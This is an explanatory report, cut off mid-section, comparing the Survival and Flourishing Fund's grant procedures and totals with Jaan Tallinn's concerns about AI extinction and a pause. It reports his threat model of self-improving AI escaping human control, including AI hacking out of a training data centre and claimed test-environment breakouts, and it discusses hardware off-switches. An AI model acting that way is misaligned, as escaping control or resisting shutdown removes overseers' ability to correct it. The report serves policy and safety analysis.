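# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants compared with Jaan Tallinn's concerns about AI extinction and a pause

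## Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and its ways of giving

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, a founding engineer of the internet calling service Skype, and one of the largest individual funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He has warned for more than a decade that AI could drive humanity extinct, and he wants the leading AI companies to slow down. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He provides most of the fund's money and lets changing groups of outside evaluators propose who should get it.

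Tallinn studied physics at the University of Tartu, then wrote computer games and worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa before Skype launched in 2003. eBay bought Skype two years later, which gave him money and, before long, free time. Around 2009 he began reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and self-taught AI researcher. Yudkowsky had argued for years that a machine much more intelligent than people would not share their goals unless somebody worked out how to give it those goals, and that nobody had yet done so. Tallinn arranged to meet him, was persuaded, and started donating to his organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

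In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The Cambridge centre does academic research, while the Future of Life Institute also campaigns. The institute says it works to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies, focusing on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Both bodies have received grants through SFF (about $640,000 for the Future of Life Institute in 2019 and 2020), and the institute later put its own money into two SFF rounds alongside Tallinn's.

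### What the fund is and who set it up

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly does not hold money. In its answers to applicants, it describes itself as a website that publishes recommendations and distributes no grants. Some payments go through a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity from which a donor recommends gifts. Others go through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation that develops the evaluation software, runs operations and pays the grants to for-profit companies. SFC names Tallinn as its primary client. SFF generally does not track what recipients do after a grant has gone out.

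SFF's stated purpose is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. That covers a good deal more than AI, and it covers animals.

Accounts differ on who founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, a third-party summary with a saved copy of SFF's homepage from February 2026, credits Tallinn as founder and lists Andrew Critch as an adviser. SFF's own biography of Critch says he "established SFF with the support of Jaan Tallinn" and co-developed the allocation procedure. Critch is a mathematician and AI researcher who had already co-founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. SFF's first funding was a 2019 grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn.

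SFF's own account is more reliable than a summary of it, and it is consistent with where the money came from. So Critch set SFF up with Tallinn's money. Calling Tallinn a co-founder is only slightly inaccurate, since there would have been nothing to set up without him, but "original and main funder" is more precise.

Tallinn has been SFF's dominant funder, according to its list of grants, which names the donor behind each one. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb also gave in 2020 and 2021, the Casey and Family Foundation once in 2021, the Future of Life Institute in 2023 and 2024, and the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson in 2024. Their grants from 2021 to 2025 come to roughly $4 million of the about $145 million that SFF counts for those years, so it is fair to treat SFF's grants from that period as Tallinn's money.

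### How the money reaches recipients

Most of the money goes out through S-Process rounds. The S-Process (for "Simulation Process") is SFF's procedure for turning evaluators' numerical judgements into recommended grant amounts. SFF calls the evaluators Recommenders, and the Funder is the donor whose money they allocate. A round takes six to eight months, and recent rounds have divided the Recommenders into Tracks with separate budgets. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve Recommenders worked in three Tracks that year, with six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track.

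For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added three Theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each round has its own Recommenders and is expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million of Tallinn's money. The fund planned to announce the results by the end of November.

Speculation Grants are for applicants who cannot wait that long. Speculators, whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen, can approve one at any time of year, and most recipients have the money within a month. The grant also guarantees the applicant a place in a coming round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A Recommender can admit an application without a Speculation Grant, though SFF says this is rare. Speculators are supposed to balance SFF's mission, Tallinn's stated priorities and their own reasoning, so his preferences influence which applications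 enter a round as well as the later stages.

Matching Pledges began in 2025. The Funder promises to match a recipient's outside donations at a set rate, such as two dollars for every dollar raised, up to a limit. SFF hopes that this will attract other donors and make grantees less dependent on it. Pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in the 2025 round, according to SFF's breakdown, and recipients still had to raise outside donations to receive that portion.

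The Initiative Committee, created in 2024, makes grants outside the rounds. It takes no applications and chooses recipients on its own initiative. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the homepage, the committee's members are Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters. The committee's 28 listed grants for 2024 range from $16,000 for a scholar of international technology governance to $4 million for Mila, the Montreal AI research institute, for its Safe AI for Humanity programme.

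SFC is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting a scheme in which leading AI companies inspect one another's security before they release a system. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it, plus up to $5 million more if other funders contribute. The prize differs from the other giving because the sponsors say in advance what they want done and pay once somebody has done it.

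### Yearly totals

SFF publishes totals for each calendar year and for each round. The yearly figures below come from the saved homepage. The round figures for 2019 to 2024 come from SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from the announcements of those rounds.

| Year | SFF's yearly total | Sum of announced rounds | Main sources of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
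| 2019 | $2M | $2.0M | SFF's own account, with Tallinn's money by way of BERI |
| 2020 | $5M | $5.4M | Tallinn, SFF's own account, McCaleb |
| 2021 | $20M | $19.4M | Tallinn |
| 2022 | $16M | $18.1M | Tallinn |
| 2023 | $33M | $42.3M | Tallinn |
| 2024 | $41M | $24.0M | Tallinn |
| 2025 | $35M | $34.9M | Tallinn |
| 2026 | not yet published | $63.6M (Main Round only) | Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz |

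The yearly totals add up to about $152 million through 2025. The two columns should agree but differ in three years. The 2022 gap is about $2 million and has no obvious cause. The 2023 gap exists because SFF's announcement for the second half of that year included, at Tallinn's request, $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. Without that money, the rounds total $32.7 million, which matches the other column.

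The 2024 gap matters more because about two-fifths of that year's total, SFF's largest up to then, went through a committee on which Tallinn himself sits. Two rounds, a general one and a smaller one for security mechanisms on AI chips, distributed $24 million, and the Initiative Committee's grants make up the remaining $16.6 million. The committee's grants may be evidence of Tallinn's concerns, but they are not much evidence of what happens when he hands the choice to outside evaluators. Any comparison of his views with SFF's grants therefore has to separate the committee's grants from those made in the rounds. This problem doesn't arise for 2025, when the round alone accounts for the whole yearly figure.

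The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its 2026 Main Round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but the total was $63.64 million. Much of the difference came from a second Funder, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and already one of the biggest donors to AI safety work, who is listed beside Tallinn on most of the 2026 grants. If the amounts are listed in the same order as the two names, which seems the natural reading, Tallinn's share is about $34 million, including Matching Pledges, and Moskovitz's is about $29 million. Tallinn's share alone would still have exceeded the estimate. But because nearly half of the 2026 money came from someone else, a grant from that round is evidence about Tallinn only to the extent that he funded it.

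### The terms and the question

Four terms need fixing before the grants can be set against the views.

Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. "Existential risk", a phrase in the names of several grantees, is broader because it also includes disasters that some people survive but from which civilisation never recovers.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, using many chips and a lot of electricity.

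A pause is a halt or enforced slowdown in developing those systems, not a ban on using AI. A hospital could keep the software it already has, but the companies would have to stop training more powerful successors or train them more slowly.

A threat model, a term AI researchers borrowed from computer security, is a person's account of what could go wrong, how it would happen, and what would prevent it. All three parts matter because people who agree about the danger often disagree about the remedy. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of its Theme round on human self-enhancement quotes a statement, signed by heads of AI companies and prominent researchers, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The organisers then argue that people should enhance their own intelligence to keep pace with the machines. Someone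 who favours a pause can sign the same statement but would rather slow the machines down. A grant for intelligence enhancement is therefore a response to the fear of extinction that does nothing for a pause, and counting it only as "AI risk" would hide that difference.

SFF says that the Funders' priorities "play a guiding role", but that evaluators may support applications outside them and "will sometimes do so". It also tells applicants that the outcome of a round varies with who reviews it. Tallinn has thus chosen a method that can fund work he would not have funded himself. He still has a good deal of influence over that method through the priorities he publishes, his part in choosing the evaluators, and the final adjustments to grant amounts that the 2025 procedure let him make.

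Delegating grant decisions may dilute the focus on Tallinn's concerns about extinction and a pause, if money he would have spent on them goes to work that matters less to preventing extinction and slowing AI. It may broaden that focus, if evaluators find dangers and remedies that he would have missed but that belong to the same worry about humanity's future. Or the evaluators may fund much the same things he would have funded himself, because he helps choose them and they work from priorities he wrote.

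## Tallinn's warnings, his support for a pause and his policy priorities

Tallinn's view of the danger from AI has changed little over the years, but he has changed his mind several times about what to do. He gave his fullest recent account of both in late April 2026 on Manifold, a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu. His points are scattered across a conversation of more than an hour and a half, but they form a coherent argument.

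### How AI would stop needing people

Tallinn's argument begins with the race between the leading AI companies, which he calls cutthroat. A company must release a capable new model quickly to keep revenue and investment coming in, and for the same reason it will use each model to help build the next. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves, already help build the infrastructure for training their successors. Tallinn has heard that chip designers are also using AI more and more. Any process that speeds itself up in this way grows exponentially. He compares it to a virus, where more viruses cause more infections, which produce more viruses.

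AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Most people find it hard to imagine a program improving itself, so Tallinn suggests imagining a company that automates one job after another, lets the people go, and finally replaces its chief executive. It then employs nobody but goes on developing AI as before. For this to happen, the software only has to be faster or cheaper than the person it replaces at each step; it doesn't have to want to be free.

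The rest of the economy then goes the same way. Robots build the data centres because human builders have become the bottleneck, and robots also guard them, so people may no longer be able to resist their spread. As more people lose their jobs, the economy involves people less, and replacing the remaining workers becomes more profitable. Eventually data centres and farms compete for land, and the farms lose because AI has no use for food. People might starve. Tallinn thinks events probably won't follow this particular story, since it has too many steps and every added detail makes a prediction less likely, but he tells it because it's easy to follow.

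Tallinn does stand by the general claim that AI may become self-sustaining, able to build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. He therefore rejects the usual reply that somebody can always pull the plug, which nobody managed to do with COVID. People can shut AI down today, he says, only because it cannot yet maintain the machinery it runs on.

He had answered the same question differently in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), a podcast interview recorded before ChatGPT existed. He compared it to asking people who fear nuclear war why they don't just get rid of the weapons. The problem is coordination, because countries and companies enter races when others do and then cannot get out. The two answers are compatible, since people could switch AI off until it sustains itself but might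 not agree to do so before then.

There may also be shortcuts that bypass the economy. In an earlier Manifold interview, from spring 2024, Tallinn said the most plausible warning shot was an AI hacking its way out of the data centre where a company was training it. Hsu doubted that AI systems were anywhere near having such a motive. Tallinn replied that anyone could already prompt a language model to play a character who wants to escape, and that text in the training data might accidentally have the same effect. He said the models lacked the skill to escape. By 2026 he believed that existing systems had broken out of their restricted test environments several times.

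The weakest step in Tallinn's account is probably the physical one. A company with no staff would still need power stations, chip factories and somebody to fix the cooling, and success at writing code is little evidence of how soon robots could do all of that. His account also assumes that governments stand by while it happens. As grounds for hope, he gives two cases in which people held back a dangerous technology: companies could have made money from human cloning but didn't pursue it, and people worked hard to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. These cases also show that his threat model describes what economic pressure does if nobody pushes back. He also hopes that the first dangerous system may be barely able to survive by itself but tempted to try, which might badly frighten people before they face a system they cannot stop.

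### How likely and how soon

When an interviewer asked Tallinn for his "P doom", the field's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction, he declined to give one. He doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy or pin down a number he is still trying to lower. But he did say that humanity would be about 80% doomed if he gave up on AI risk completely.

So 80% is not his estimate for the actual world, which must be lower if he thinks his work helps at all. How much lower depends on how much difference he thinks one rich donor can make, which he didn't say.

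Tallinn is also unsure about timelines. He expects years rather than decades, but he isn't 90% sure of any particular claim and mostly defers to *AI 2027*, a forecast that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025. If he had to bet, he would say that transformers, the design behind today's language models, are enough to get there without another breakthrough. Like Tallinn, the AI Futures Project now wants a slowdown. In July 2026, it proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Tallinn's trust in the group's forecasts does not commit him to that date.

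His latest warning sounds starker. In early December 2026 he told the BBC that humanity could die out within the next few years. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years,' Skype Co-Founder* (2026) reported this as a risk if AI isn't regulated, while Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reported it as a risk if AI slips out of human control. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, went further and wrote that Tallinn "expects" extinction if control fails. All three describe the same interview, so they don't confirm one another. But each includes a condition, much the same one as in April, so "a few years" is a warning about what follows if nothing is done.

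Tallinn cares most about preventing extinction and ranks other dangers well below it. In 2021 he named AI as the greatest threat to humanity's existence and synthetic biology as the second, and left third place for something nobody has thought of yet. He did not list nuclear weapons, which he considered a clear existential danger only from the mid-1930s to the mid-1940s, before physicists knew whether the first explosion would destroy the planet.

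He also worries little about s-risks, the possibility of futures with suffering on an enormous scale, because he thinks such a future is a very narrow target to hit by accident. He also mentioned reasons from game theory and decision theory, but explained them only by saying that people who fixate on the idea may become dysfunctional. That is a reason not to dwell on such futures, but it doesn't address how bad or how likely they are.

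### From a six-month pause to a moratorium

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in frontier AI development. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and Tallinn says the institute wanted to give society some time to react. When Hsu asked him in 2024 whether he was close to calling for a moratorium, Tallinn stressed that the letter covered only frontier experiments, which he called "completely reckless", and not AI in general.

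Six months seems short for a danger of this size. Tallinn explained in 2026 that the institute had debated the question internally, and had set a period partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. He didn't explain the reasoning, but presumably a deadline makes it clear when companies have failed to pause, whereas they can ignore an open-ended appeal for years without ever clearly refusing it. He gave this explanation three years later, knowing that no pause had happened, so it may make the original debate sound tidier than it was.

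The same year, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Survival and Flourishing Fund later quoted in its Theme round on human self-enhancement. Unlike the letter, the statement proposed no remedy. Tallinn was on the centre's board by that December, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a conference biography.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 superintelligence statement was more demanding. As Tallinn summarises it, there should be wide support from society and scientists before anyone rushes to build a superintelligence that people would probably lose control of. The statement replaced the fixed six-month period with a condition, so a company could no longer comply just by waiting and then carrying on as before.

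By December 2026 he was calling for a moratorium. Daily Baltic reported that he wanted to halt "further training AI models", while International Business Times reported that he wanted to stop developing frontier models. Taken literally, Daily Baltic's wording would cover even small, specialised models. International Business Times's version is more likely to be what he meant, because it fits what he said in 2023 and 2024. Both reports are consistent with the good future he described in April, in which companies slow down a lot and everyone else learns to use existing AI tools. He told the BBC that people could keep using current models while they prepared more carefully for the next step.

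### Who would stop the race

Tallinn doesn't think AI companies can stop by themselves, because a company that slows down alone drops out of the race while the others continue. He says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, once planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety, but the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and others had caught up. In April 2026 Tallinn saw the first serious counterexample in the decision by Anthropic, in which he was an early investor, to hold back its strongest model, Mythos. He was also encouraged that Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos that January.

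Tallinn describes the situation as a game with four players. In his view, the AI companies have little freedom because they must keep releasing the best model. The US government is the most powerful player but is deeply conflicted, since much of the country's economic advantage comes from these companies. The Chinese government says reasonable things, but he admits he can't tell what lies behind them. The rest of the world has most of the people and resources and is "asleep at the wheel".

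When an interviewer asked about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal for an international treaty, Tallinn neither endorsed it nor preferred another plan. He said treaties would be easier once more countries understood how much trouble they were in. A pause would need international coordination, and he thinks people are too quick to assume that China would refuse.

His strategy has gone through at least three stages. For the first decade or so he supported a few small research groups and tried to make the subject respectable in universities. In 2024 he said he was moving from research funding towards "more direct action", which included legislation and a seat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. By April 2026 he thought the effort to influence lawmakers hadn't got far with the current US administration, so he was turning to the public, hoping that popular demand for rules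 would make it easier for politicians to act.

Tallinn left the first stage partly because he doubted safety research itself. He said in 2024 that companies use almost every advance in understanding AI to make AI more capable. Two years later he complained that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that a donor can be fairly sure of having an effect without knowing whether it is good or bad. He also estimates that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on AI safety. At that ratio, safety research would struggle to keep up even if none of it helped make AI more capable.

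Tallinn points out a difficulty with appealing to the public. People in the West typically say AI is bad when asked about it, but they don't mention it when asked what is bad. Their worries about AI are mostly about jobs, so some campaigners would like to talk about jobs and hope that the benefits carry over to extinction risk. Tallinn instead thinks people should say what they are actually worried about, without dismissing the other problems, because solving those won't save anyone from extinction. He does want a broader coalition, but one with more people who are worried about AI.

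He is less sure what would persuade the public, and said he had no very good prescription. He likes demonstrations of what AI can do, especially ones that the companies have no interest in giving. His example was OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, which he considered good on balance despite its risks because it let people see what the latest models could do. Without it, he thought, most of the same risks would exist unnoticed.

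Tallinn still has some hope that governments will act. In December he listed some recent steps in the right direction, and according to Daily Baltic one of them was the Trump administration's decision to block the release of an advanced Anthropic model. He wants more rules of that kind and now hopes public pressure will produce them.

### The six priorities

Tallinn also lists six policy priorities on his website. The notes to the 2024 Manifold episode *Jaan Tallinn* describe them as his top priorities for reducing AI extinction risk. He went through all six when Hsu asked him what would have happened five years from then in the best possible world.

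The first is certification for data centres. Companies would train frontier AI only in centres certified to guarantee certain invariants, a programmer's term for properties that stay true whatever else happens. Tallinn is worried here about the training period, when a company spends months feeding electricity and data into a system that nobody can see inside. He argued that society has some experience of regulating how people use a technology, but almost no guarantees about what happens during those months.

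Global off-switches, the last item on the list, depend on hardware, as the first item does. Tallinn borrowed the idea from synthetic biology, where scientists make an engineered organism dependent on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, so that it can't survive if it escapes. Similarly, AI chips could depend on a steady supply of cryptographically signed tokens, short digital messages that only an authorised party can issue. A secure part of the chip would check for the tokens and turn off the rest if they stopped coming. He called this a high-level sketch. SFF later held a separate funding round for proposals for mechanisms of this sort, known as FlexHEG.

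MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a policy document from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes an off switch, which is the ability to stop frontier development, from a halt, which is the decision to use that ability. Countries could build an off switch without agreeing to a halt. It might also appeal to governments that care more about terrorism or international stability than about extinction, since the same monitoring would help with those problems. A disaster that everyone recognised as a warning could then lead to a short pause, with the means of enforcing it already in place. A grant for off-switch research therefore makes a pause more feasible but does not make anyone more willing to agree to one.

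Speed limits would cap how fast AI systems run. Tallinn thinks they could eventually run a million times faster than people, who would then be more like plants to them. In 2021 he used the same gap to argue that brain implants would not let humans keep up, because faster communication between brain and computer doesn't help much if the brain itself is slow. Only uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, would fix that. He thought intelligence enhancement might still be worth having, since a smarter species would have more margin for error when it built AI, but he expected AI to arrive before uploading did. He therefore supports the idea behind SFF's self-enhancement round with qualifications, and would not expect enhancement to replace a slowdown.

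The remaining three are legal and institutional. Liability laws would assign responsibility for harm to whoever could most easily have prevented it. Labelling requirements, which he considers the easiest of the six, would ensure that nobody mistakes AI output for human work. He said only that veto committees were a governance idea and more complicated. The name suggests a body that could refuse permission for something, such as a large training run. If so, veto committees would come closest to a pause.

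None of the six priorities is itself a pause. Certified data centres and off-switches would let governments enforce one, and a veto committee might be able to order one. Liability would make recklessness more expensive. Speed limits would restrict how fast a finished system runs, but companies could still build more capable ones. Labelling would not affect the pace of development. Someone who knew Tallinn only from this list would think he wanted frontier AI carefully regulated, and might not expect him to call for a moratorium.

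For the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants that Tallinn had provided guidance on his priorities. This seems to have been the same page rather than new instructions. In the copy of the announcement on Granted AI, a directory of grants, the guidance is only a title, "Jaan Tallinn's philanthropic priorities", followed by text on eligibility. Two of that year's Theme rounds, on climate change and animal welfare, match none of his six priorities.

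### Whether the list puts pressure on companies

After SFF published its total for 2024, a critic on the online forum LessWrong told Tallinn that his policy priorities put little or no real pressure on AI companies to avoid reckless development. The critic also wrote that the priorities were too complicated and full of potential loopholes, and that most lacked both broad public legitimacy and an established means of enforcement.

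The critic thought liability had been a good idea, but said lobbying had made such laws harder to pass. Labelling was useful, in the critic's view, but changed little. Veto committees would give a false sense of security, because companies had repeatedly influenced, restructured or ignored the boards and trusts meant to restrain them. The critic was harshest about the technical proposals, arguing that certification, speed limits and off-switches might even help the companies, which could go along with years of complicated proceedings and undermine the result once it stopped being useful to them. The critic suggested funding local coalitions against new data centres instead, since residents and environmental groups were already organising.

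Tallinn thanked the critic and replied that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and that he had passed the comments on to the people drafting it. So other people help draft even the document that evaluators use to learn what Tallinn wants. Since the page was out of date, the six items are best read as his position in 2024, and the evaluators of 2026 may have worked from a revised version.

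The objection is right about political pressure, because every item on the list needs a government willing to impose it and none would produce one. Tallinn's own turn towards popular demand in 2026 points to the same gap, whether or not the exchange influenced it. But the critic undervalues the hardware proposals. If a campaign succeeded and the United States and China agreed to stop training larger models, each would want to know whether the other was cheating. Certification and off-switches might let them find out, which protests outside data centres couldn't do. The political and technical work depend on each other, so a donor who wanted a pause would have reason to pay for both.

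### A checklist for the grants

The table separates Tallinn's views on the danger, the remedy and the means of enforcement. His positions are as of 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| | Tallinn's view | What would fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI that sustains and improves itself could escape control and end in human extinction, within years | Work on loss of control and self-improving AI |
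| Danger | Lost jobs and other harms from AI are real, but solving them won't prevent extinction | A weak match at best for grants that deal only with those harms |
| Danger | Synthetic biology is the next biggest threat (2021); extreme suffering is a low concern | Biosecurity fits, and work on suffering risks does not |
| Remedy | Stop developing more powerful frontier models and keep using the existing ones | Advocacy for a pause, or research on how one would work |
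| Remedy | Safety research may also speed up AI | Technical safety research fits the danger, and fits the remedy only if it doesn't help build stronger models |
| Enforcement | Governments must act, with public demand behind them and international agreement | Public campaigns, demonstrations of AI capabilities, legislation and diplomacy |
| Enforcement | Certified data centres and off-switches (2024) | Secure chips and ways of checking what data centres are doing |
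| Enforcement | Speed limits, liability, labelling and veto committees (2024) | Legal and policy work on these measures, most of which would regulate AI without pausing it |

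## How the S-Process turns evaluators' judgements into grants

In an S-Process round, Jaan Tallinn mostly leaves judging the applicants to evaluators called Recommenders. Each Recommender scores how much good each applicant would do with more money, and Tallinn scores how much he wants to rely on each Recommender. Software combines these scores into a list of grants, which Tallinn can change before the money goes out.

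### Getting into a round

SFF accepts applications all year, through a form that also requests a Speculation Grant. Nearly every application that reaches the Recommenders has received one of these grants, so the Speculators do most of the early screening. For the 2026 Main Round, applicants had until 22 April to apply, and Speculators had two more weeks to award grants. Applicants who received a Speculation Grant after that kept the money but had to wait for the next round.

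Speculators make grants from budgets, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pays money back into those budgets in a later round. If the repayment rises with how much the Recommenders end up recommending, which would be the obvious design, Speculators do best by guessing what the Recommenders will like. Their judgements would then be less independent than they appear.

Speculators can also determine how much an applicant gets. At the end of a round, SFF compares each Speculation Grant with the amount the round recommends. If the recommendation is higher, SFF pays the difference. If it is lower, the applicant keeps the Speculation Grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $32,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and normative theory, which had already received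 a Speculation Grant of $480,000. The $448,000 difference is more than half of the $850,000 by which Speculation Grants exceeded the round's recommendations that year.

### Scoring the next dollar

Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but SFF doesn't ask them to evaluate each one fully because their time is limited. They can also encourage organisations to apply.

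For each application they want to support, they then draw a marginal utility function, a curve that shows how valuable the next dollar would be given what the applicant has already received. Unlike a single mark out of ten, the curve lets a Recommender show both how valuable the first dollars would be and how that value changes as the grant grows. For example, a superb small charity might need $200,000 to hire two people and have no sensible use for another million, while a merely good one might be able to spend several million at about the same value per dollar.

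After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which shows how the same curves would have distributed more money. The AI Futures Project would have received only $20,000 of an additional $5 million. The Recommenders had already recommended about $2 million for it and evidently thought that was nearly enough. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had a much smaller recommendation of $548,000. It would have received $220,000 of an additional $5 million and $1.2 million of an additional $15 million. When the money ran out, the Recommenders therefore saw more use for the next dollar at METR, even though they had recommended a much larger grant for the AI Futures Project.

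The Recommenders meet to discuss their evaluations and then revise their curves. In the second half of 2023, they chose what to discuss by approval voting, in which everyone can vote for as many topics as they like. The software recalculates the grants as opinions change, so people can see how much money a disagreement affects before they discuss it at length. The curves become final at the end of the last meeting.

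### The allocation rule

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) announcement for the second half of 2023, the software then takes the Recommenders in turn. On each turn, it assigns some money to the applicant that Recommender values most at the margin.

Suppose applicant j has already received x dollars, and let u(i, j, x) be the value that Recommender i puts on j's next dollar. On i's turn, the money goes to the applicant for which u is highest. The source of the x dollars presumably doesn't matter, since a charity can hire the same staff with anyone's money. SFF treated outside money this way in 2023, when it included Lightspeed Grants' decisions in the calculation to avoid overfunding groups that had applied to both programmes.

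Tallinn also draws curves, which specify how much he values letting each Recommender direct the next dollar. These curves determine how much money each Recommender gets to direct. The value can fall as the amount rises, so he could be much less keen to trust someone with a second million dollars than with the first. In its simulations of extra money, the Survival and Flourishing Fund used Tallinn's curves for the first $5 million, because he had drawn them that far. For the remaining $10 million it had to extrapolate, so it divided the money among the Recommenders in proportions derived from his curves.

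The "simulation" in the procedure's name refers to the many delegations that the software lets Recommenders and Funders try out. Tallinn can see what would happen if he relied twice as much on one evaluator and half as much on another. This helps him understand the choice, but it also means he could start from the grants he wants and look for evaluators' shares that produce them. The published results don't show whether he has ever done so.

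### A worked example

A simplified round might have two Recommenders, A and B, and $300,000 to give away in steps of $100,000. The applicants are a campaign to halt frontier AI development, an alignment laboratory (which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a biosecurity project (which works on protection against dangerous pathogens). Real rounds have more Recommenders, far more applicants and smooth curves instead of steps. Tallinn also draws a curve for each Recommender, where this example gives each a fixed number of steps.

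Each cell gives the value of an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | A's values | B's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt campaign | 10, 8, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 1 |
| Alignment lab | 5, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 1 | 5.5, 3.5, 1 |
| Biosecurity project | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 2 | 5, 2.5, 1 |

Suppose Tallinn lets A allocate two steps and B one. A goes first and gives $100,000 to the campaign, which A values at 10. B then gives $100,000 to biosecurity, B's best option at 9. On the next turn, A values a second step for the campaign at 8 and a first step for the lab at 5, so A gives the campaign another $100,000. The money has run out, so the lab gets nothing.

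The table below repeats the calculation for the other ways of dividing the three steps, and for a single evaluator who uses the averages.

| Who allocates the steps | Halt campaign | Alignment lab | Biosecurity project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A all three | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| A two, B one | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| A one, B two | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| B all three | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
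| The average of A and B | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

When A has two steps and B one, the campaign gets two-thirds of the money, although B thinks the campaign is worthless. The lab gets nothing because it is neither Recommender's first choice, even though both like it and its first step has the highest average value. It would have received $100,000 if Tallinn had relied entirely on A or entirely on B.

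SFF intends this. It attaches a note to its results saying that the system generally favours things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. The rule helps contested ideas, such as a halt to AI development, because their supporters don't have to persuade a majority. It equally helps contested ideas unrelated to Tallinn's worries. B's zero means only that B won't fund the campaign. If B thought the campaign would do harm, say by discrediting more moderate regulation, the turn-taking would give B no way to reduce the money A allocates to it. B would have to change A's mind in the discussion, or Tallinn's afterwards.

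Tallinn's choice of shares also strongly affects the grants. Moving one step from A to B halves the campaign's grant and pays for the lab, even though neither Recommender has changed any numbers. So when SFF's grants change from year to year, the Recommenders may have different opinions, or Tallinn may have given larger shares to different Recommenders.

In the second half of 2023, the Future of Life Institute joined Tallinn as a Funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant round. Both Funders had the same applications and the same six Recommenders. In the published list, the institute's roughly $1.5 million went to four organisations, with half going to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group. Tallinn's money went to more than thirty organisations. The two Funders must have differed in how they relied on the Recommenders, in their final adjustments, or in both.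 The comparison isn't clean, because Tallinn had much more to give and a grant from one Funder reduces what the same applicant needs from the other.

The shares also moved far in 2025, when the three Freedom Track Recommenders directed about $14 million instead of the planned $2 million to $4 million. That would have been very unlikely if Tallinn had wanted to hold them to the plan.

### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

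In 2024 and 2025 SFF added a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, that partly offsets the bias towards favourites. It averages all the Recommenders' curves and allocates money as if that average were one more person's opinion.

In the example, A, B and the simulated evaluator each allocate one step. A picks the campaign and B picks biosecurity. The simulated evaluator then compares a second step for the campaign (worth 4 on average), a second step for biosecurity (2.5) and a first step for the lab (5.5). It picks the lab, so the lab receives a step even though neither human ranked it first.

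Unlike turn-taking, averaging is affected by the scale of each Recommender's numbers. When A takes a turn, only the order of A's own values matters, so multiplying them all by ten would change nothing. In a plain average, A's inflated numbers would outweigh B's so heavily that the campaign would get $200,000 and the lab $100,000, as if B had never taken part. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that in 2025 it weighted the average to give every Recommender equal influence, which suggests that it corrects for differences of scale.

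The simulated evaluator directed about a tenth of the money in each of those years, so the general rule still mostly holds. It provided most of the 2025 recommendation for FAR AI, an AI safety research group, and none of the much larger one for MIRI. The Recommenders as a group may still have thought well of MIRI, because even a high average curve may drop below those of other applicants once somebody has given the applicant more than a million dollars.

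### How Matching Pledges raise a score

Applicants can ask for some or all of their money as a Matching Pledge, and they choose the deadline and the rate. In 2025 the rate could range from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar.

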